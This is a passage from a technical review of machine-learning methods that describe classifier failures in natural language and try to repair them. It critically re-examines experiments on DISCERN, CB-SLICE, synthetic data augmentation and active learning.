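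An IMDB feature has a more serious mismatch. Its description mentions the word "favorite" in the context of a negation, but the rule accepts any review that contains "favorite" and the letters "no", even inside "know". Almost any long review with "favorite" in it will match. A developer has to read the code to know what an edit tested.

Researchers can also test a description by having a language model edit texts to make the change it describes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models. The explainer takes two chatbot answers and writes descriptions of what the higher-scoring one does better. A language model then adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls.

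Explanations written by GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. He and colleagues then trained smaller explainers to prefer explanations that had passed, and these succeeded 38% to 48% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's explanations may have failed because the rewrite was clumsy, since no rule can verify that the edit removed the behaviour and nothing else.

### Explanations taken from the classifier's own concepts

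In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to using a separate model to explain a classifier's errors after the fact. Such a model has no access to how the classifier reached its answer, so its explanation may be wrong or reflect its own biases. When a classifier had labelled a group of photographs of women as men, one such method gave "native" as a keyword for the group, and Domino, the image method from the earlier benchmarks, gave "man".

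Their alternative requires a concept bottleneck model. This is a classifier that first estimates whether an image shows each of a list of concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then chooses a label from those estimates alone. CB-SLICE takes the images that the model got wrong and measures how much each concept affects the label:

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ).

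Here ĉᵢ is the model's estimated probability that concept i is present, ŷ is its original label probabilities, and D measures how far the new probabilities are from ŷ. A concept scores highly if switching it on or off would change the prediction a lot. CB-SLICE keeps the highest-scoring concepts, clusters the errors by the model's estimated probabilities for them, and reports the concepts that contribute most to placing an image in its cluster.

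On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds, CB-SLICE traced one group of misclassified landbirds to a wrong estimate of "medium size", which is a more specific explanation than the background. About 94% of the medium-sized birds are waterbirds, so the model could have learned to associate that size with waterbirds. The model also classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, which suggests that the background alone doesn't cause the errors.

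CB-SLICE also found the known failing groups more reliably than the other methods in most comparisons. On Waterbirds, its precision at 10 was about 0.8, compared with 0.53 to 0.72 for Domino. Domino scored 1.00 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up.

The method's last step selects concepts that determine which cluster an image belongs to, and these are not necessarily the concepts that caused the wrong label. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also gives reason for caution, at least about methods that derive concepts from an ordinary network, because many of their visually compelling explanations did not reflect what the network computed.

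Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE only on images, and it needs training data with concept labels. A developer with an ordinary text classifier would have to train a second classifier of the type CB-SLICE requires, and its errors might differ from those of the first. Konforti and colleagues' criticism applies to DISCERN, whose explainer is not given the classifier's predictions. It applies less to UNMASK, where GPT-4o also proposes features without access to the classifier, but a feature counts as confirmed only if removing it changes the classifier's output.

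## Experiments that retrain the classifier on generated examples

A developer can try to repair a systematic error without knowing its cause. The newspaper's editor could use synthetic augmentation, which here means having a language model write a few hundred more articles about the business side of sport, labeling them Business and adding them to the training set. The editor may not need a description for this, because they could show the language model some of the misfiled articles and ask for more like them. Menon and Srivastava compared augmentation with and without descriptions in their main experiment with DISCERN.

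### Two prompts that differ by one sentence

They used the same three datasets as before: TREC questions, AG News articles and COVID-19 tweets, which the classifier sorts by sentiment. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 2,000 questions, 1,500 articles or 4,000 tweets. They kept the training sets small to imitate a project with little labelled data.

DISCERN's loop then found and described the failing clusters. GPT-3.5 wrote up to 100 new texts for each cluster, and Menon and Srivastava retrained DistilBERT with 500 or 1,000 of these texts added. Each accuracy below is an average over five seeds, which are training runs that differ only in their random choices. They compared four ways of prompting GPT-3.5:

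- **Exemplars only.** The prompt contains texts from the failing cluster and instructions to write 100 more, varied in their details but similar in style and content.
- **First description.** The prompt also contains the explainer's first description of the cluster.
- **Refined description.** The prompt contains the description that came out of the refinement loop instead.
- **Keywords.** GPT-3.5 lists keywords for the content of the whole dataset, and each cluster gets the one that suits it best.

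The two description prompts include the same exemplars as the first prompt and almost the same instructions, adding only the description and the requirement that new texts satisfy it. The comparison measures what a description adds to exemplars, but it doesn't show how well a description would work alone. For every prompt, Menon and Srivastava generated texts only for clusters whose description had passed DISCERN's thresholds, so the results don't cover failing clusters without such a description.

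The added sentence may also help because it names the class, which could keep GPT-3.5 from writing texts that belong to other classes. The explainer has to include the class name in its first description, whereas the exemplars-only prompt contains no label. The class name is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the refined descriptions did better than the first ones on AG News, and the refined description of the AG News cluster on internet regulation no longer includes "Sci/Tech".

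### How much the description added

| Dataset, generated texts | Before | Keywords | Exemplars only | First description | Refined description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 500 | 58.48 | 71.91 | 77.09 | 76.99 | 77.20 |
| TREC, 1,000 | 58.48 | 75.69 | 78.04 | 78.98 | 79.21 |
| AG News, 500 | 75.80 | 80.52 | 80.03 | 79.75 | 80.39 |
| AG News, 1,000 | 75.80 | 80.76 | 80.68 | 80.96 | 83.44 |
| Covid tweets, 500 | 47.68 | 51.16 | 51.07 | 51.12 | 51.55 |
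| Covid tweets, 1,000 | 47.68 | 49.29 | 48.08 | 48.60 | 49.06 |

The total gain from DISCERN splits into two parts. Write A for accuracy:

A(refined) − A(before) = [A(exemplars only) − A(before)] + [A(refined) − A(exemplars only)].

The first bracket is the gain from the generated texts without any description, and the second is what the refined description adds.

| Dataset, generated texts | Gain without a description, points | Further gain with the refined description, points |
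|---|---|---|
| TREC, 500 | 18.61 | 0.11 |
| TREC, 1,000 | 19.56 | 1.17 |
| AG News, 500 | 4.23 | 0.36 |
| AG News, 1,000 | 4.88 | 2.76 |
| Covid tweets, 500 | 3.39 | 0.48 |
| Covid tweets, 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Average | 8.51 | 0.98 |

Generating examples without a description produced 94% of the improvement on TREC with 1,000 texts and 64% on AG News with 1,000 texts. The AG News row is the only one in which the refined description's advantage over the other prompts was statistically significant by itself. On TREC, the refined description's 1.17-point advantage over no description is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds (1.53 with the refined description and 1.74 without one).

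Menon and Srivastava also tested all the settings together. They report p = 0.05 for refined descriptions against exemplars only and p = 0.09 for refined against first descriptions, and call both marginal. A paired t-test on the six differences in the table gives the same value:

t = 0.98 / (0.96 / √6) ≈ 2.5, with 5 degrees of freedom, so p ≈ 0.05.

Here 0.98 is the average difference and 0.96 is its standard deviation. This test assumes the six settings are independent, but the two settings for each dataset share a starting classifier and the same evaluation texts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the result indicates. The refined description still probably helps a little. It did better in all six settings, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries if the settings were independent.

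The keywords did slightly better than the refined descriptions in two settings, by 0.13 points on AG News with 500 texts and 0.23 on the tweets with 1,000. On TREC they did worse than exemplars alone, by 5.18 and 2.35 points. But this isn't a fair comparison of keywords and sentences, because the explainer based each sentence on one cluster, whereas the same keywords were used for the whole dataset. Keywords written for each cluster might do much better. Menon and Srivastava adapted this baseline from the work of Hua and colleagues, who never used their features to generate data.

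### Starting classifiers with too little training

A gain of almost 20 points from 1,000 machine-written questions is surprisingly large, and part of it may be unrelated to the content of the questions.

According to the paper's appendix, training consisted of three passes through the data in batches of 32, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) that rose steadily over the first 600 steps. But 2,000 questions make only 63 batches, so three passes take 189 steps. If Menon and Srivastava used these settings as listed, training ended when the learning rate had reached 31% of its intended maximum. With 1,000 more questions, there were 282 steps and the rate reached 47%. The sum of the learning rates over all steps grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so it increased by a factor of

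(282 / 189)² ≈ 2.2.

The retrained classifier thus received over twice as much training, whatever the new questions were about, so the first column of gains probably overstates the value of generated data. The second column is unaffected because the classifiers retrained on questions from the exemplars-only and description prompts both received the extra training.

Too little training could also produce the failing clusters themselves. The median failing cluster on TREC had an error rate of 100%, as would be expected if the classifier had not yet learned to output one of the six labels. *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) advises developers to generate data for failing groups only as a last step. According to the paper, a model with many such groups is probably undertrained, and better data or modelling should come first.

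A suitable control would be to train the original classifier for longer, or to add texts with no useful content. *MisSynth* (2025) includes the second kind. It fine-tunes language models on generated examples to recognise logical fallacies, and in one version it replaces the generated passages with "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, but keeps the answers. Any gain that remains must come from the format or the answers. Menon and Srivastava make no such comparison for the generated texts as a whole.

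### Errors inside the failing clusters

A repair that works should lower the error rate on the texts it targets. Menon and Srivastava report the median error rate of the failing clusters on two datasets, before and after retraining DistilBERT with 1,000 generated texts:

| | TREC | Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100.00% | 72.73% |
| Exemplars only | 3.17% | 30.95% |
| First description | 4.76% | 40.91% |
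| Refined description | 0.00% | 27.78% |

The clusters improved greatly, but again most of the improvement came without a description. The refined description lowered the median by about three more points. The first description did worse than none on both datasets, by ten points on the tweets, even though overall accuracy was slightly higher with it. Perhaps a description that is too broad leads GPT-3.5 to generate texts that help outside the cluster instead of within it.

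Menon and Srivastava apparently tested the retrained classifier on the same texts that GPT-3.5 had imitated, so these figures are weaker evidence than accuracy on new texts would be. They find the clusters in the validation set, put texts from those clusters into GPT-3.5's prompt, and report accuracy on the validation set. Neither their paper nor the instructions published with their code describe a separate test set, although they may have held out some of the validation texts without saying so.

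In the newspaper example, such an overlap would make retraining look more effective than it is. GPT-3.5 reads the fifty articles about sport business and writes hundreds of close imitations, with the same clubs and the same kinds of deal. After retraining, the error rate falls from 60% to 10% on the original fifty articles, but only to 40% on fifty new ones about other clubs and other deals. The editor who evaluates on the original 1,000 articles sees 25 fewer errors, a gain of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy. On 1,000 new articles with the same mix of subjects, there would be ten fewer errors, a gain of one point.

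The overlap would inflate the results of all the prompts, since each contains exemplars, but it would distort the comparison between them much less. The refined description might have a small unfair advantage, because the loop adjusts it for up to five rounds to fit the same validation texts.

### Another network, another embedding, another explainer

The gains were less consistent for RoBERTa-large, a much bigger network, which Menon and Srivastava trained on 1,500 questions, 500 articles or 4,000 tweets. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over the five seeds.

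| Dataset, generated texts | Before | Exemplars only | First description | Refined description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 500 | 70.85 | 71.99 ± 14.04 | 72.25 ± 11.95 | 78.11 ± 3.38 |
| TREC, 1,000 | 70.85 | 85.26 ± 3.13 | 86.51 ± 1.98 | 88.54 ± 0.90 |
| AG News, 500 | 41.20 | 58.88 ± 10.57 | 58.60 ± 10.35 | 55.44 ± 14.50 |
| AG News, 1,000 | 41.20 | 61.96 ± 9.47 | 64.28 ± 10.67 | 67.00 ± 10.39 |
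| Covid tweets, 500 | 55.10 | 50.76 ± 1.42 | 52.35 ± 1.48 | 51.75 ± 1.76 |
| Covid tweets, 1,000 | 55.10 | 46.45 ± 3.07 | 48.08 ± 1.39 | 47.64 ± 0.91 |

On the tweets, every version of the repair made the classifier worse, by 2.75 to 8.65 points. The two rows of tweet results appear only in the appendix. The main text covers TREC and AG News and describes the improvements over exemplars as consistent, although the refined description scores 3.44 points below exemplars on AG News with 500 texts.

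Neither that loss nor the gain of 5.04 points in the next row means much, given standard deviations of about ten points or more. Undertraining is again a likely cause. With 500 articles and the listed settings, training takes 48 steps and the learning rate reaches 8% of its maximum, so it's not surprising that the network started at 41.2% on a four-class task. The most convincing row is TREC with 1,000 texts, where the refined description added 3.28 points and the spread between seeds was small.

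The embedding and clustering settings affected accuracy far more than the descriptions did, by as much as a factor of ten. When Menon and Srivastava clustered the TREC questions with Ada, an older OpenAI embedding, DistilBERT's accuracy with 1,000 generated texts was 65.76% when the texts were generated from exemplars only, 67.61% with first descriptions and 68.18% with refined ones. The refined descriptions therefore added 2.42 points to exemplars only, about twice as much as with the newer embedding. But all three accuracies are 11 to 12 points lower than with the newer embedding. The clustering algorithm's distance setting also differed between the two embeddings, so the cause could be cluster size rather than embedding quality.

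Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the explainer gave the best evidence that the wording matters. Menon and Srivastava again added 1,000 generated texts:

| Description | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None (exemplars only) | 78.04 | 80.68 |
| GPT-3.5, first | 78.98 | 80.96 |
| GPT-3.5, refined | 79.21 | 83.44 |
| GPT-4, first | 81.12 | 86.44 |
| GPT-4, refined | 79.62 | 86.85 |

GPT-4's refined descriptions raised accuracy on AG News by 6.17 points over exemplars alone, compared with 2.76 points for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's descriptions account for more than half of the total gain of 11.05 points. GPT-3.5 apparently still wrote the training examples, so the difference must come from the descriptions.

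But the loop contributed little of this. Refining GPT-4's first description raised the score by 0.41 points on AG News and lowered it by 1.50 points on TREC. There are no standard deviations for these runs, so the drop on TREC may be chance. Still, a better explainer made more difference than feedback from an evaluator, perhaps because GPT-4's first description was usually specific enough. Menon and Srivastava later tried GPT-4o and the version of it used in ChatGPT as explainers, and both beat GPT-3.5. The cheaper GPT-4o mini did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on AG News.

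A developer can also repeat the whole procedure on the retrained classifier. Menon and Srivastava did this for four rounds, and accuracy rose in each round with or without descriptions. With exemplars alone, it took four rounds to reach the accuracy that was reached in three with descriptions. If texts are easy to generate, a developer may prefer to run an extra round and leave out the explainer and evaluator.

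### Examples that people label

A year earlier, He et al. generated data for clusters of examples on which a classifier did badly. They didn't use descriptions, but they had people check the labels. They worked with classifiers that were already good, BERT on SST (sentences from film reviews) and RoBERTa-large on MNLI (with the labels "neutral" and "contradiction" merged). They looked for clusters in one half of the validation data and used the other half only for evaluation.

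Before generating anything, they estimated whether more data would help a given cluster. Let M be the original classifier and M′ a copy further trained on a mixture of the original training data and part of cluster c. They then calculate two quantities:

GC(c) = Acc(M′, other texts in c) − Acc(M, other texts in c)

IC(c) = Acc(M, all validation texts) − Acc(M′, all validation texts).

GC (generalisation in context) is the improvement on cluster texts that M′ has not seen. IC (interference in context) is the drop in overall accuracy. A good candidate for new data has a high GC and an IC near zero.

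On a third dataset, Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, He and colleagues found high interference however they formed the clusters. The labels were inconsistent. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" counted as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" did not. He and colleagues concluded that the dataset needed cleaning and left it out. Even if a description of one of these clusters had been accurate, more examples would not have helped.

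They also compared ways of forming clusters. With a general-purpose embedding, errors were spread almost at random across the clusters and GC was close to zero. Embeddings from the classifier itself worked better, so they used those. DISCERN's clusters had very high error rates even though it uses general-purpose embeddings, perhaps because its classifiers were much weaker.

Twelve people with experience of language models then worked on one cluster each. Two of the clusters came from SST and ten from MNLI. GPT-3 generated new examples from the sentences in each cluster, and each participant spent up to 90 minutes labelling them and keeping those the classifier got wrong.

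| | SST, failing clusters | SST, all | MNLI, failing clusters | MNLI, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.45 | 93.77 | 60.57 | 93.46 |
| Automatic paraphrases of the cluster | 80.02 | 92.26 | 53.32 | 86.45 |
| New examples, one cluster at a time | 83.60 | – | 65.03 | – |
| New examples, all clusters together | 83.00 | 94.32 | 64.85 | 93.62 |

The overall gains are tiny. SST's evaluation half has about 436 sentences, so a gain of 0.55 points means two or three more classified correctly. The gain in MNLI's failing clusters is more convincing but uneven. When He and colleagues repaired one cluster at a time, accuracy rose in five of the ten, stayed the same in four and fell in one. When they pooled the clusters, it rose in seven and stayed the same in three.

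Finding the right clusters did matter. When the participants' process started from randomly chosen SST sentences, average accuracy in the failing clusters fell to 78.91% and overall accuracy to 93.17%.

He and colleagues named some of the clusters. One example in the cluster "Suspicion v.s. Fact" pairs a premise about Americans who suspected that Communists had infiltrated Washington with the hypothesis that Communists did infiltrate it. But the names only help readers of the paper understand the clusters. The gains therefore show what exemplars and human labels can achieve without a description. They were measured on separate evaluation texts and from a much stronger starting point than DISCERN's.

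### Images and replications

*LADDER* (2024) uses written hypotheses to repair image classifiers. A language model reads sentences associated with the images and proposes what the classifier may depend on, such as water in the background of a bird photograph. The method then estimates which existing images have that attribute, balances a held-out set by it, and retrains the network's last layer. This resembles the group-based repair in UNMASK, except that the groups come from sentences instead of exact rules.

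*LADDER* reports better results than earlier methods in all its tests, which cover six datasets and over 200 classifiers. The method adds no generated images to the training data, so it avoids any harm they might do, but its results can't show whether a description improves generated examples.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of DISCERN's retraining experiment, and no text-classifier study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the exemplars-only comparison. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) cites DISCERN but studies models that combine images with text.

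An exact replication would be difficult. Menon and Srivastava have released their code, but their Covid tweets are available only from them on request. They also note that a later change to the software that prepares texts for Mixtral, their evaluator, slightly and irreversibly altered their results. A looser replication would be more useful. It would need a fully trained classifier, a test set not used to find clusters, and the same pair of prompts.

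### How generated examples can do harm

Adding more generated text can lower accuracy. On the Covid tweets, DistilBERT's accuracy was 1.9 to 3.0 points lower with 1,000 generated tweets than with 500, depending on the prompt, and RoBERTa-large's was more than four points lower with every prompt.

Wrong labels are one plausible reason. All the texts in a DISCERN cluster have the same correct label, and the generated ones presumably inherit it without anyone checking. The refined description of one failing cluster of tweets is about "combatting price gouging", which fits both angry and grateful tweets. If GPT-3.5 varies the details as instructed, some of its tweets may well express a different sentiment from the exemplars. If 30 of 100 generated tweets had wrong labels, they would outnumber the handful of real tweets on that subject in the training set. Wrong labels are less likely when the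 description is of a news topic, since the topic largely determines the label.

A developer could have a model screen the generated texts. If it keeps only texts to which the existing classifier gives the intended label, most of the labels will be right, but the screening will remove the texts that would correct the classifier's errors. Keeping the texts that confuse the classifier means that more of the labels will be wrong.

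*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Cross-domain Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025) tried screens of both kinds. The task is to decide how two pieces of text are related when no word like "because" marks the relation. None of the versions consistently beat a classifier trained without generated data. The only consistent and significant effect was that screens based on confusion made results worse. He et al. avoided the dilemma by having people decide the labels.

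Generated examples can also be too similar to one another. *FormalRx* (2026) presents a model that checks whether a mathematical statement written in a formal language has the same meaning as the original. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on faulty statements produced by rule, for example by changing a number or reversing an equality. The comparison model had a precision of 0.968 but a recall of 0.053, so it was nearly always right when it reported a fault but missed about 95% of the faults. It had learned to detect the patterns left by the rules, and it labelled almost everything else as correct. The main model, trained on examples that followed a written taxonomy of errors, had an F1 score of 0.881, against 0.100 for the comparison model.

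This is encouraging for descriptions, because the experiment that used a written taxonomy of the errors also produced much better training data. But the researchers replaced the whole method of generating examples, so the taxonomy may account for only part of the improvement.

In DISCERN, all the generated texts belong to classes with failing clusters. Any pattern typical of GPT-3.5's writing, such as tidy openings, will therefore occur mainly with those labels, and the classifier could learn it as a new shortcut. Testing on human-written texts would show any resulting drop in accuracy, but not its cause.

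*The Impact of Synthetic Data Augmentation on Discourse-Pragmatic Function Classification* (2026) sorts generated examples by their distance from the real ones in embedding space, then trains separate classifiers on near, intermediate, far and randomly chosen examples. Applying the same procedure to DISCERN could show whether a description helps because it keeps the new texts close to the cluster or because it lets them vary more.

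Finally, adding examples to some classes changes the balance of the training set. Suppose the newspaper has 375 training articles in each of its four classes and adds 1,000 generated articles to Business. The share of Business rises from 25% to 55%, and each other class falls to 15%. If the new articles resembled the class as a whole, a well-trained classifier would multiply its odds of Business against Sport by

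(0.55 / 0.25) / (0.15 / 0.25) ≈ 3.7.

An ordinary match report that mentions money, which used to get a probability of 0.7 for Sport and 0.3 for Business, would now get about 0.6 for Business. The error rate would drop on sport business and rise on sport.

He et al. measured an effect of this kind on SST. When they forced every cluster to contain only one label, as DISCERN does, training on part of a cluster raised accuracy on the rest of it by 13.2 points on average but lowered overall accuracy by 19.3 points. On MNLI, overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so the loss depends heavily on the dataset.

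*AutoGeTS* (2025) found similar side effects in a classifier with fifteen classes. When the method generated texts to improve recall on the first class, recall rose by 0.4% on that class but fell by 20.0% on the thirteenth and 28.3% on the fifteenth. The overall F1 score fell by only 0.4%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the losses.

Menon and Srivastava don't report how their generated texts were distributed among the classes, so it is unclear how much a shift in class balance contributed to the losses on Covid tweets. A developer can prevent the shift by adding texts to the other classes as well, or by generating only enough to bring small classes up to the size of the largest.

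## Experiments that use descriptions to choose texts for labelling

Instead of generating articles, the newspaper could pay people to label real ones from its archive. In active learning, the developer trains a classifier on a small labelled set, chooses which unlabelled texts people should label next, and retrains the classifier with the new labels. A good rule for choosing texts lets the classifier reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. A description could serve as such a rule, because the developer can use it to find more texts of the kind that the classifier gets wrong.

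### Random and uncertain texts

Any new rule has to beat two standard ones. The first is random choice. The other is uncertainty sampling, which selects the texts on which the classifier is least confident and which *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) calls the most popular method for choosing from a pool. *REAL* (2023) lists three classical measures of uncertainty. If p₁ is the classifier's highest label probability for a text and p₂ the second highest, they are

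least confidence = 1 − p₁, margin = p₁ − p₂, entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A text is uncertain if its least-confidence score or entropy is high, or if its margin is small. The measures can disagree, as with these two newspaper articles:

| Probabilities of the four labels | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| 0.45, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.86 |

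The margin favours the first article, where the classifier hesitates between two labels. The other measures favour the second.

Uncertain texts may also be the hardest for people to label correctly. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, used three sets of tabular data to test whether labelling errors remove the benefit of choosing uncertain examples. With correct labels, choosing by margin raised balanced accuracy, averaged over the course of labelling, by 1.09 to 1.77 points over random choice. Uy then added wrong labels, in some tests mostly to the difficult cases. Even at a noise level of 0.30, the average advantage never fell below zero.

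### Descriptions as a filter

Menon and Srivastava used DISCERN's descriptions to choose texts from the part of each dataset's training data that they had not used to train the classifier. They used Mixtral, the evaluator, to check whether each text satisfied a description. They then added the matching texts to the training set with their correct labels and retrained DistilBERT. For comparison, they instead added texts chosen at random or by least confidence.

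Menon and Srivastava plot accuracy against the number of added texts, averaged over five runs. Using descriptions to choose texts gave higher accuracy than choosing at random, mainly on TREC and the Covid tweets. Choosing the texts the classifier was least confident about usually gave higher accuracy than using descriptions, especially when few texts had been added, but the difference shrank as the number grew.

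The shrinking lead is weak evidence that descriptions eventually do as well. Two rules that select from the same finite pool share more of their choices as they select more texts. If each takes half the pool, about half their choices will be the same even if the rules are unrelated. Extra labels also tend to help less as the training set grows, which narrows the gap between the curves.

The comparison also favoured the descriptions in two ways. First, as in the augmentation experiments, the final score apparently included the validation texts that the descriptions were based on. Second, finding the failing clusters required labelled validation sets about as large as the initial training sets (roughly 2,000 questions for TREC). The least-confidence rule doesn't need these labels. A developer may want a labelled validation set anyway, but otherwise the money spent on labelling it could have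 paid for more training labels.

Even the advantage over random choice may not come from the wording of the descriptions. The labelling experiment has no control like the exemplars-only prompt. Menon and Srivastava could have selected the texts whose embeddings lie closest to the failing cluster, without using any description, and that might have worked just as well.

In the appendix, they tried ranking the pool instead of filtering it. They embedded the descriptions and the unlabelled texts with LLM2Vec, which adapts a language model to produce embeddings, and sorted the texts by their similarity to the descriptions. They then measured the classifier's error rate on the top K texts. It was higher than on random texts, but consistently and significantly lower than on the texts about which the classifier was most uncertain.

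### Why uncertainty is hard to beat

This result is plausible because uncertainty comes from the classifier itself. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it gets 70% of its predictions right when p₁ = 0.7. The chance of an error is then 1 − p₁, so a calibrated classifier is most likely to be wrong on the texts it is least confident about. Real classifiers are only roughly calibrated, but ranking texts by confidence is often still useful.

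A description names a kind of text but doesn't indicate which of those texts the classifier already handles well. It can also match many texts outside the failing cluster (in an earlier example, only 31% of the matches came from the cluster). In the newspaper example, wrong matches lowered the error rate among matching articles to about a third, whereas a calibrated classifier would misclassify about half of the articles with p₁ near 0.5.

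Uncertainty can also change after each round of labelling. Once the classifier has learned to classify sport-business articles correctly, it should become more confident about them, and the least-confidence rule will select other texts. The description will keep selecting sport-business articles until someone replaces it.

The least-confidence rule may have suited Menon and Srivastava's classifiers particularly well because they had little training, and a briefly trained network probably makes many of its errors with low confidence. A fully trained classifier that relies on a shortcut might make more errors with high confidence that a description could find.

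Using groups of texts as well as confidence can find more errors than using confidence alone. Edisa, the method of Hua and colleagues, groups texts by their embeddings and the classifier's predicted probabilities, although it describes the groups by features and not in sentences. Hua and colleagues also tested a version without the embeddings, which formed groups from the predicted probabilities alone. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, 57.8% of the texts this version flagged were errors, compared with 54.0% of an equal number of least-confident texts. For the full version, the figures were 60.1% and 53.0%.

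They then used Edisa to choose training examples for BERT on QNLI, starting with 1% of the training data and averaging ten runs. Between 3,000 and 10,000 training examples, choosing with Edisa gave significantly higher accuracy than choosing at random or by least confidence. By 16,000, Edisa and least confidence reached similar accuracy. This is the most direct evidence here that groups can improve on confidence when choosing texts to label. But it comes from one dataset, and Edisa also learned from a labelled validation set that the simpler rules didn't use.

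### Errors made with high confidence

Descriptions are more likely to help with errors that the classifier makes confidently, because the least-confidence rule selects those texts last. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call these errors unknown unknowns. In their example, the dogs in the training images are black and the cats are white or brown. The classifier learns to rely on colour and confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

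Something similar could happen at the newspaper. The thirty misfiled sport-business articles have a club's name in the headline, and the classifier gives them a probability of about 0.8 for Sport. Suppose it files the other twenty correctly, but with a probability of only 0.55. The least-confidence rule would then favour articles like those twenty. Labelling them Business would do little to correct the classifier's reliance on club names, because none of their headlines names a club. The description "The headline names a sports club, and the article is about business" would select articles like the thirty misfiled ones, while the broader description "The article is about the business side of sport" would select both kinds.

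To search for such errors, Lakkaraju and colleagues first take the texts or images that the classifier has given one chosen label with confidence above 0.65, and group them by similar features and confidence. Each group has a short description made of conditions on the features, such as the presence of certain words. An algorithm then repeatedly chooses a group and has a person label one item from it.

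To choose a group, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to the group's average reward so far:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of labels so far and n is the number from this group. Suppose that finding an error earns a reward of 1 and labels cost nothing. If group A has yielded 6 errors in 30 labels and group B has yielded 1 in 10, A scores 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 and B scores 0.10 + 0.86 = 0.96. The algorithm tries B next, because ten labels are too few to rule it out. The actual method also subtracts a labelling cost and gives less weight to older results, since each error it finds leaves fewer in the group.

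On 25,000 images of cats and dogs, the method came closer to the best possible search than random choice or choosing the least confident items. In one run, it sampled heavily from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were absent from the training data, and less from white cats, which were in it. Lakkaraju and colleagues report the same ranking on three text datasets. However, all the methods chose only from predictions with confidence above 0.65, which put the least-confidence rule at a disadvantage because the most uncertain predictions had been removed. The result supports using described groups to search among confident predictions, but it doesn't show that using them is better when searching a whole pool.

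Some confident errors are also to be expected. As *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) points out, any confidence below 100% allows for mistakes. A calibrated classifier gets 50 of 1,000 texts wrong when it is 95% confident about each. A fairer count subtracts the errors that the confidence scores already predict:

excess errors = (number of errors) − Σ(1 − p₁).

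For the fifty sport-business articles, the confidence scores predict 30 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.45 = 15 errors. The classifier makes 30, so the excess is 15. A description that picks out texts with a large excess of errors provides information that the scores lack.

### Does uncertainty miss shortcuts?

Later evidence suggests that Lakkaraju and colleagues go too far in arguing that uncertainty can't reveal unknown unknowns because the classifier has no useful information about them. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty sampling. The gain came from selecting examples that show the model which feature it should use, such as those with rare product categories or unusual backgrounds. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. DistilBERT and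 RoBERTa are pretrained, so uncertainty sampling may find more of their shortcuts than the white-dog example suggests.

Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, also used a pretrained network but found that choosing images by uncertainty worked slowly. One of their datasets, ColoredMNIST, contains handwritten digits whose colour usually predicts the label. They divided 4,000 images among four sources, which are like the different hospitals that scans might come from. In one source, with a tenth of the images, the link between colour and label was reversed. Their method averages the network's uncertainty over each source, picks the source with the highest average, and favours uncertain images within it. The table gives the average number of labels needed to reach each level of worst-group accuracy.

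| Rule | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source, then uncertain images | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Equal numbers from every source | 257 | 360 | Not reached |
| Most uncertain images | 350 | 736 | Not reached |
| Random images | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Choosing individual images by uncertainty beat random choice, but choosing a source first took about a fifth as many labels to reach 60%. Averaging helps because a group's average confidence can be noticeably low even when it contains confident errors that would be missed individually. In the newspaper example, the misfiled articles have a confidence of 0.8, which may not look suspicious. The average over all fifty sport-business articles is 0.70, which would be low if the other articles averaged 0.93.

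When the data's sources are unknown, a description could define the groups instead. But the method's advantage shrank when Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues mixed the sources so that up to 10% of each came from the other kind of data. A description that barely passes DISCERN's thresholds could produce a far more mixed group. The method also gained little on CelebA, a dataset of faces, where the researchers suspect the shortcut was harder to learn than the correct feature.

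### Recent ways of selecting texts with language

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ways language models are now used in active learning. *LAUD* (2025) is close to DISCERN's filter, but the developer's prompt names a category to recognise, such as coffee products, rather than a kind of text on which an existing classifier fails. A language model picks out the product names it is most confident belong to the category, and people or another language model label them. These labels are used to start the active learning.

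In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), the texts already have correct class labels, and annotators label whether each text belongs to a particular error slice. A small second classifier learns to recognise the slice from these labels, and uncertainty sampling selects which texts to label next. On toxic comments, the classifier learned to recognise slices about women or Christians from a few hundred labels. With fewer than 1,000 labels, it hardly improved at recognising slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad".

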